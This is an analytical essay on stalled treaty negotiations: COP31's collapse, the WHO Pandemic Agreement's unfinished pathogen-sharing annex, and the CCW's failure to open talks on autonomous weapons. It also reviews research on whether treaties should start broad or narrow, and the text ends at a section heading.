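The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country's exit from the climate convention itself is due in 2027. Trump's first withdrawal, in 2020, lasted less than four months because the next president could rejoin Paris with a signature. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention the same way or would need a new Senate vote. The treaties impose no penalty for either exit.

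The convention's 31st conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026 and closed on 22 November, two days late. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that it was the first since 2009 to end without an overall political agreement. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the text, and the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries then refused to accept a text without one. Because the conference decides by consensus, either group's refusal was enough to prevent an agreement.

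The two sides disagree about who was in the majority. European Parliament Research counts more than 130 parties that refused the draft. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. They also report that negotiating groups with more than 100 developing countries had not supported the demand for wording on fossil fuels. Both accounts come from organizations with a stake in the argument. A vote might not have saved the wording, because even the higher count is only around two-thirds of the convention's 198 parties, and a rule like the ozone protocol's would also have required a majority of the developing countries.

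The rest of the climate treaty system kept working despite the failure. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that governments agreed on 36 agenda items, including moving an adaptation fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of the adopted outcomes as limited or procedural. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary pledge to get 35 percent of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

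Pressure for a voting rule has grown since. According to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP We Need #6*, a blog that campaigns for such a change, Panama had warned the hosts that it would object to any outcome without a way to decide by simple majority when consensus fails. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said afterwards that there was scope to "improve, modernise and reform" the process. But a proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico to write voting into the convention had been set aside on the opening day, and the separate item on how the parties make decisions ended without consensus. Chatterjee and Kung explain that this item passes automatically to next year's conference under Rule 16, which is part of the rules that the parties have never adopted.

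## The WHO Pandemic Agreement: no signature until the annex is finished

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) chose to settle the details of their Pandemic Agreement before signing it, whereas climate negotiators left the details until after their convention. The World Health Assembly, where every member has a seat, adopted the text on 20 May 2025, but no government can sign it yet. Under Article 31, it "shall be open for signature after adoption of the Annex" (WHO, 2025). The annex will cover the sharing of dangerous pathogens and of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. It was due in May 2026, and members are still negotiating it.

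Once the agreement opens for signature, it will need ratification by any 60 states to enter into force. No single country could therefore block it, whereas any one of 44 named states can block the nuclear test ban treaty.

### Samples in return for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine few Indonesians would be able to afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework for pandemic flu, under which vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in return. The framework covers only influenza, and a company that works from a published genetic sequence instead of a physical sample can often avoid signing.

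Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement extends the idea to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. States that find one would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. Participating companies would sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it made them, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

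Members have already agreed on those percentages, but they left the annex to settle which pathogens it covers, what the contracts contain and which companies are "participating manufacturers". Until the annex is finished, the percentages have little effect, because a company that does not participate owes nothing.

### What the signature rule was for

Members had already missed a May 2024 deadline for the agreement itself. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, describe tense trade-offs in the final weeks of three years of talks. Postponing the annex let members adopt a text, but no one could sign it until the annex was finished, which limited what anyone could gain from the delay.

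Without the rule, the rest of the agreement could have taken effect first, including duties to improve disease surveillance, which weigh most heavily on poor countries. The vaccines would have remained a promise. Under Articles 27 and 28, an annex proposed after entry into force binds only the parties that accept it. A country with a large drug industry could have ratified the agreement and then refused the annex. Because the annex must come first, one ratification covers both, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspection rules. (Governments may still ratify with reservations, but not ones that defeat the treaty's purpose.)

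As a second safeguard, Article 12 requires all parts of the sharing system to start "simultaneously", so poor countries won't have to hand over samples for years while they wait for the vaccine contracts.

### Two models

The Africa Group and the European Union brought rival designs to the July 2026 session. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, finds much in common between them. Both would use a WHO-coordinated network of existing laboratories, databases that meet WHO's standards, and binding contracts. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any genetic sequence made from it, so that others could trace where the data came from.

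| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data stay | With the country or region that supplied them | In existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
| How users get access | Through national or regional institutions, after accepting their terms and signing a contract with WHO | By several routes, with different conditions |
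| Main priority | Control by the supplying state and early binding duties for users | Compatibility with existing practice and wide participation |

The African model gives the supplying country something to withhold if a company won't sign, but researchers would have to deal with many national bodies, perhaps during an outbreak. The European model would be faster to join and less disruptive, but a company that can already get what it needs from an open database has little reason to accept a contract.

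Contracts are the hardest part of the dispute. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity (33 mainly developing countries, including China, India and Brazil), submitted complete draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties from the start. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. That would again postpone details that the annex was supposed to supply.

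The European Union and other industrialized countries reasonably object to requiring full contracts from every user. A university laboratory studying a virus may never make a product, and heavy obligations at that stage could slow research or lead scientists to get their data elsewhere. The flu framework handles this by requiring much less of universities than of vaccine makers. Every user could sign at the start but owe money or vaccines only once it had a product, which would address much of both sides' concern. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has blamed ideological polarization for the deadlock.

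Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American group that campaigns for access to medicines, would separate benefit-sharing from access to pathogens. Under its proposal, *IGWG 7* (2026), companies' duties would begin when they register and sell a product, and governments that join the treaty would enforce those duties. Nobody would need to prove which sequence a company had used. However, the rule would apply only to companies selling in those countries, and the states that find pathogens would lose their main source of bargaining power.

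### The missed deadline and the text since

On 1 May 2026 negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). On 22 May the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027. It also widened the negotiators' task to include "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder thinks this leaves less room for a system of voluntary benefits. The Assembly could have met in special session as early as the end of 2026 if negotiators had finished sooner, but people close to the talks thought that unlikely.

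By the end of the September session, negotiators largely agreed on what should happen after a country detects a pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account from Third World Network, lists four steps:

- The country identifies the pathogen and assesses the risk.
- It notifies WHO.
- Designated institutions make samples and sequences available.
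- Permanent identifiers go on both.

But negotiators had not agreed to make any of this a legal duty. Many countries, especially developed ones, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.

One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries objected to access contracts and early benefits. Developed countries want samples early but resist paying for them at that stage. Each side is waiting for the other to define its obligations first.

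Negotiators also disagreed about whether the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential should be open or closed. Most developed countries wanted it to cover pathogens "including" those on a list and new ones that met certain criteria. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of", which would limit the system to those two groups and make it clearer when companies had obligations. Delegations were confused about the status of some draft text that was both in brackets, which normally mark disagreement, and highlighted in yellow to show convergence.

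The ninth session ran from 2 to 13 November. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, again insisted that neither access nor benefits could come at the other's expense. Pakistan responded to the argument that companies could get sequences anyway. It said that finding data somewhere was not the same as lawful, traceable access, and that countries would share faster if they could see what they received in return. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators that they did "not need to design a perfect system for all time."

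At the close, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, but after nine rounds there was still no agreement (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March 2027.

### What the rule protects and what it delays

The signature rule has kept governments negotiating. They have met for nine formal rounds in about sixteen months, and they have a mandate, a draft and a new deadline. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could drop verification in 2001 because their treaty remained in force without it, whereas the Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force.

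The rule also delays everything else in the treaty, including a global network for supplying vaccines and equipment in emergencies, measures to spread production to more countries, and a conference to oversee the treaty. The Assembly also told the working group to finish the annex before preparing the conference's rules of procedure, its budget and the design of the supply network.

The loss is smaller than the number of articles suggests, because many contain phrases such as "as appropriate" or "subject to available resources", and a government that wants to help can do so without a treaty. The Assembly has urged states to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes before it enters into force. Voluntary compliance is a weak interim arrangement, though, because governments were free to share vaccines during COVID-19 and the rich ones mostly supplied themselves first.

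WHO's members made faster progress on the International Health Regulations, the older treaty on reporting outbreaks, which has a different rule for amendments. Amendments bind every member that does not reject them in time, so they don't have to wait for ratifications. Members adopted a set of amendments in June 2024, and most took effect in September 2025. They include a new "pandemic emergency" alert and a funding mechanism that the Pandemic Agreement would also use. But they require much less of drug companies than Article 12 does, so members also had less to argue about.

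While the talks continue, poor countries go without guaranteed vaccines, but companies can still use sequences from public databases. This suggests that rich countries are under less pressure to finish. But the drug industry is not entirely comfortable with the delay. In July its international federation, IFPMA, complained of a "clear shift away" from open sharing in recent outbreaks (*Statement on PABS Instrument*, 2026). If countries withhold more samples and data, companies will have a stronger reason to want an agreed system.

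Voting could break a deadlock in principle. The Assembly, unlike the climate conference, can adopt treaties by a two-thirds majority. It voted on the Pandemic Agreement in committee, where 124 countries were in favor, none against and 11 abstained, according to WSWS's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025). But the annex needs both the countries where vaccine makers are based and the countries expected to provide samples. Outvoting the European Union would lose many of the first group, and outvoting the Africa Group would lose many of the second.

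### The United States outside WHO

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. It was among 59 countries absent from the committee vote. The talks have continued without it, which removes a likely opponent.

The agreement could work without American ratification. It doesn't require any particular country to ratify, and drug companies would sign contracts directly with WHO, so an American manufacturer could take part even if its government did not. China and India, both very large vaccine producers, are in the group pressing for binding contracts.

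The greater danger is that the United States will get pathogens by another route. Its recent health memoranda with several African countries contain their own terms on sharing specimens and biological data, some of which *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) compiles. If American companies can get samples through their own government, they have less reason to sign with WHO. African governments would also be giving away individually the access that the Africa Group is trying to bargain over collectively. The longer the annex takes, the more such arrangements governments can make. Peacekeeping and coalitions similarly filled the gap that Article 43 of the UN Charter left.

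Long negotiations also lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the beginning, says Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who helped lead the original talks and returned in November as co-chair (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Amprou would accept a less ambitious text and build on it, though the usual risk is that the later additions are never made.

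Members left themselves no fallback if the annex talks fail. They could have applied the flu framework's contracts to other pathogens until the annex was ready, or let the rest of the agreement open for signature after a fixed date. Now the Assembly would probably have to adopt a revised treaty text to open the agreement for signature without the annex.

If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, governments will have three years left to bring the Pandemic Agreement into force within five years of its adoption. WHO's only earlier treaty of this kind, the 2003 convention on tobacco, needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months to enter into force. At a similar pace, the Pandemic Agreement could take effect in 2029. Another one-year extension would leave only two years to collect the 60 ratifications it needs.

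## Autonomous weapons: a protocol blocked under a consensus rule

WHO's members could adopt the pandemic annex by a two-thirds vote if they had to. But the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) act only by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. On 21 November 2026 they ended a conference in Geneva without opening negotiations on a protocol for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Most parties had been willing to negotiate one.

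### Three protocols in 1980, two more since

Governments adopted the CCW in October 1980 as a framework convention with three protocols. Its own articles deal with matters such as scope, membership and amendment, while the protocols contain all the restrictions on particular weapons. Protocol I bans weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, and Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons such as napalm. A state must accept at least two protocols to join the CCW, whereas it can join the climate convention without joining any of that convention's protocols.

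The parties added a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, tightened the mines protocol in 1996, and in 2003 added a protocol on clearing unexploded shells and bombs after a war.

Both new protocols required fairly little of the strongest armies. No country was using blinding lasers in battle, and the US Defense Department had renounced them a few weeks before the parties agreed on the ban. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, so armies kept the ones that measure distance and guide bombs. The 2003 protocol bans no weapon, and many of its duties apply only where "feasible". The United States, Russia and China eventually joined both. Agreement on autonomous weapons is harder to reach because armies are already investing in them and many governments want to ban some kinds outright.

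Under the convention, governments must adopt any further protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which the parties take to mean by consensus. The protocol then takes effect once 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that do. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol could therefore stay out, but the consensus rule also lets it block the protocol for everyone else. It may well want to, because a protocol would bind allies it fights alongside and make the weapon less acceptable even for states that don't join.

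### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group also worked by consensus. One early session ran until 3am, and Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* criticizes Russia and the United States for objecting even to calling human control a critical issue.

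In 2021 the experts could not agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference. That December, the United States rejected a binding instrument and proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). The conference ended without binding controls (Klare, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, 2022).

Fourteen states, most of them Latin American, submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol in 2023. That November the parties gave the experts a much smaller task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. In the Dutch government briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the country's disarmament ambassador called this "a carefully crafted formula". The wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines work on the same document.

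Until the experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026, any delegation could reopen any paragraph, because the group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization.

The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude weapons whose user picks the particular target and the moment of attack, such as a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has chosen. Under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of operations, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible.

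日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on official documents, also gives the main criticism. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, found that the experts had mostly restated general principles. They had not agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people or those whose behavior users cannot predict, although the second ban had wide support.

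### The American and Russian objections

Both governments argue that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. The United States told the UN in 2024 that this law "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations". In a paper of 4 November 2026, it argued for a non-binding text, which governments could apply without waiting for ratifications and revise as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

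The argument about speed is weak. The American paper proposed a first version of its guidelines by the end of 2029. Treaty supporters wanted a draft protocol by 2027 or 2028, and because it needed only 20 ratifications, it might have entered into force at about the same time. The argument about revision is better, because the CCW's parties need consensus to amend a protocol and have nothing like the ozone treaty's adjustments.

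Jurist reports that Russia made the same point about existing law and raised procedural objections. Russia also cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests and stay within the consensus framework.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any armored vehicle it finds in a valley over the next six hours. The law requires the commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, but the commander does not know which vehicle the drone will find or who will be beside it. Existing law applies to this attack, as Washington says, but the general rule does not specify how much the commander must know in advance, and governments disagree about it.

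Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same states less strongly, as "supporting or open to" one. Some of them may not be CCW parties, since the campaign's August count of over 70 states included only 66 parties (Stop Killer Robots (2026)). The later count still suggests that a clear majority of the 128 parties support or are open to a treaty. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain was not, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*.

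### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted one.

They were considering several rival mandates for the expert group. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, had written a compromise, which Løvold (2026) describes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The table compares the proposals with the outcome.

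| Mandate | What the experts would write | Due | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's compromise | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

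Schialer's version had majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
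| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

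Delegates did not seem to know what a "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is already a framework. By 2:00 the supporters had given up any guarantee of a treaty, and Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold favors a treaty and the meetings were closed, so who objected to what is less certain than the final text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the talks ended just before 5am.

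According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the official final document, the experts are to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus among the experts. They meet for ten days a year, at an estimated cost of $348,700, and report to the parties in 2028.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. It is some progress, since the experts must now write the instrument and previously had to write only its elements. But Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol in 2028, just as they could in 2026. In 1994, members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave their negotiators a firmer mandate, to write a legally binding text, and those talks still collapsed after the United States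 rejected the draft.

Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate without a specified outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". Any state that supported a treaty could have blocked such a mandate, because every party has a veto. None did, probably because that would have left them with no mandate at all.

### Leaving the forum: landmines and cluster munitions

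Twice before, governments that could not get a ban through the CCW negotiated one elsewhere. The tightened mines protocol of 1996 still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's invitation.

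In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate limits on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. It took effect in August 2010 and had 112 parties by July 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026).

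By leaving the CCW talks, these governments quickly got real prohibitions. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions, but about 50 states rejected it because the cluster munitions treaty already gave them a stronger rule. The consensus rule let them block the protocol despite the military powers' support.

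The drawback of negotiating bans among willing states was that the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. It also sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty because they fear Russia, a powerful neighbor outside it, and Lithuania has left the cluster munitions treaty as well.

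Japan makes the same argument for staying in the CCW. It told the UN in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if the states with advanced technology took part, and that it wanted "effective rules" rather than binding ones. A treaty without its neighbors Russia, China and North Korea would restrict Japan's forces but not theirs. Autonomy is also harder to check than a stock of mines, because the same drone may be autonomous or not depending on its software.

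### Whether New York will take over

A majority of the UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution over any state's objection. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" rather than starting treaty talks in New York. This sent the question back to the forum where Russia and the United States have a veto. "Instrument" can also mean guidelines, so the 163 states that voted for the resolution do not necessarily support a treaty.

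Løvold concluded after the conference that states wanting legal rules must now look elsewhere. Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners had also suggested a separate process after the 2021 conference failed. The Austrian and New Zealand ministers called for new international law at that time, but in November 2026 both countries were still asking for a mandate inside the CCW.

The Assembly has twice adopted treaties that were blocked elsewhere: the nuclear test ban in 1996, after India objected, and the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, by 154 votes to 3, five days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. Both were finished treaties, whereas negotiators on autonomous weapons have only the elements of one. Any group of states could use those elements as a first draft.

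The Assembly could instead call a negotiating conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its disarmament committee normally finishes work in early November, so the next regular chance to propose such a conference is the autumn of 2027. By then the CCW's experts will have held both of that year's sessions, in March and in late August.

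## What research on treaties says about starting broad and adding detail later

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons accepted a vague mandate in November 2026 rather than get none. Many diplomats defend such bargains by arguing that a weak agreement grows stronger once everyone has joined. Researchers who have compared treaties have found only limited support for this idea, though their samples are small and leave out agreements that states never concluded.

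### Fourteen broad treaties against seven narrow ones

The political scientist George Downs tested the idea on environmental treaties. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), he called its supporters transformationalists because they expect governments that keep meeting and sharing information to want more cooperation over time. They advise treaty designers to admit nearly every state, begin with soft commitments, require near-unanimity for changes, and respond to violations with negotiation instead of penalties. The 1992 climate convention comes close to this pattern.

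Downs and two colleagues started with 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen had every feature on the transformationalists' list when governments signed them. Seven others began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more states later. The researchers then estimated each agreement's "depth", meaning how much its members' behavior had changed between the signing and the latest published accounts.

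The median narrow agreement was 53 percent deeper than the median broad one, and nearly a third of the broad ones appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Membership of the narrow agreements also grew by an average of 308 percent, to about four times its original size.

Across all 50 agreements, the correlation between depth and strength of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. Ten agreements provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in national courts, while 35 had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Downs took the correlation as a sign that governments won't make demanding promises unless they can punish governments that break them. It could also mean that governments write both deep commitments and strong penalties when they care about a problem.

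Downs admitted that the depth scale was crude. It counts every change after signing as the treaty's effect, whatever the cause. For example, the members of a commission on pollution in the North-East Atlantic agreed to ban oil-based drilling fluids, but Downs noted that the industry had by then developed water-based ones, which made the ban much easier to accept. Seven agreements is also a very small sample, and the states that founded them may simply have been keener to act.

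Downs argued that a narrow start works only if it brings real benefits without the states that stay out, as a landmine ban does for countries full of mines. A ban on missile-defense research among developing countries would achieve almost nothing, because those countries were not doing the research. Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom published a fuller critique of the transformationalists in 2000, "The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?"

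### Why a narrow start can go deeper

Many international organizations begin with far fewer members than their founders want. Downs, David Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that founders can have good reason to start small.

Suppose five countries want to cut pollution by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, none will accept a stricter standard than its own figure, and they decide by consensus. If all five negotiate together, they will agree on 10 percent. If the three most willing go first, they will agree on 30 percent, and if the other two join later, the founders can block any attempt to lower the standard. A consensus rule makes the first agreed standard hard to change, which helps a treaty that starts small and strict but makes it hard to strengthen one that starts large and weak.

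The two reluctant countries still need a reason to join a treaty stricter than they would like. Trade restrictions gave some countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol, and cheaper technology can have the same effect. Without either, the treaty may stay small.

Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, disputed the assumption that members must choose between many members and deep commitments. Gilligan (2004) showed that this trade-off arises when all members have to adopt the same policy. In the five-country example, letting each country commit to its own figure produces the largest total:

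| Arrangement | Cuts | Total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All five, one standard | 10 each | 50 |
| Three most willing, one standard | 30 each | 90 |
| All five, each at its own figure | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | 150 |

The Montreal Protocol partly adjusted its terms to each country's situation by giving developing countries ten more years to comply. Gilligan also points out that it entered into force with only 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption. A treaty can therefore have few members and still cover most of the problem. The example in which each country chooses its own figure is weaker because it assumes that countries choose honestly. Under the Paris Agreement, governments write their own plans and have an incentive to promise less than they could do.

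Research on world trade provides some evidence of the trade-off. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), both of which have worked by consensus. Each increased trade between its members most when it had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more countries joined. But later members were often poorer countries with less to trade, so the fading may have been due more to which countries joined than to the number of members.

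Thomas Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and separated several features that others had grouped together as depth. They found that specific obligations discouraged countries from joining, monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and promises of assistance attracted members. This is encouraging for anyone who wants monitoring and enforcement in the first agreement. But negotiators probably include monitoring mostly where they already know that governments will tolerate it, and in environmental treaties it often means little more than submitting a report, which is much easier to accept than letting foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory.

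### Why lasting terms are worth a fight

States that want to cooperate must first agree on terms and then enforce them. Scholars had generally thought that cooperation was easier when states expected to deal with one another for a long time, because each side could punish cheating later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agreed that this expectation helps states enforce a deal but argued that it can make a deal harder to reach.

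In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different deal, but both would rather have either than none. Each waits for the other to give way, and both lose something while they wait.

Suppose the better terms are worth 1 unit a year to the state that gets them, and each state loses 2 units for every year without a deal. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the terms run from the day of signature and a future unit is worth as much as a unit now.

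| | Terms last 2 years | Terms last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of getting the better terms | 2 units | 20 units |
| Longest wait that could pay, if the other side is sure to give way | 1 year | 10 years |
| Chance that the other side gives way within a year needed to justify waiting that year | 100 percent | 10 percent |

With two-year terms, a state that waits a year loses as much as it would gain from better terms, so neither state has much reason to wait. With twenty-year terms, a one-in-ten chance that the other side will concede is enough to justify waiting a year. Both governments can easily believe they have that chance, and then both wait. If the agreement had a fixed end date, so that delay also shortened the terms, the longest worthwhile wait would be a third shorter in each case, but it would still be ten times as long with twenty-year terms as with two-year terms.

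Fearon's own version uses a discount rate, the amount by which leaders mark down future benefits each year, instead of a fixed number of years. The average length of a standoff is inversely proportional to that rate. In one illustration, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, the standoff then lasts a year on average. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it would last two years.

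Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. He acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear answer if negotiators can offer every compromise in between. The article's historical evidence also illustrates his argument more than it tests it, because nobody can measure how much a government cares about the future.

Still, it matches how some talks have gone. In the trade round that ended in 1967, governments made the decisive concessions just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. Fearon observed that deadlines the negotiators set for themselves had been largely useless. Two rounds later, negotiators let even the deadlines set by the US Congress pass three times while the United States and Europe waited for each other to concede on farm subsidies. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the arms race was costly, but he wrote in June 1955 that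 the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

A framework convention contains few terms worth holding out for, so the hard bargaining comes when states negotiate the protocol, which contains the terms that will last. Fearon concluded that states may find an arrangement harder to create if they expect it to be stronger. Negotiators on the pandemic annex are arguing over contracts that could bind drug companies for decades, which may be one reason they have needed so many rounds.

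Waiting is riskier in talks among many states because the others may go ahead alone. When talks on the European single market stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany put pressure on Britain by raising the prospect of their own free-trade area. A consensus rule removes that threat while the talks stay in the same forum. In Geneva, Russia could hold out over autonomous weapons with no risk that the other parties would adopt a protocol there without it.

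### Fixed terms as an alternative to vague ones

If long-lasting terms encourage governments to hold out, negotiators can shorten them. States often do this, as the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), a study of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. Governments were more likely to include an end date or an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend its duties, when they were unsure how an agreement would turn out.

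Koremenos's results suggest that governments facing uncertainty can write specific rules now and set them to expire or be renegotiated later, as the NPT did with its original 25-year term. But the rules may expire before governments agree on new ones, as New START's did in February 2026.

A random sample is better than the usual method of picking famous cases. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson asked whether uncertainty also explains the flexibility of the climate agreements, and chose them partly as a "fascinating and intrinsically important case". The agreements are important, but a researcher who picks cases for that reason will not learn what ordinary treaties look like.

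### Enough transparency to catch cheats, little enough to stay safe

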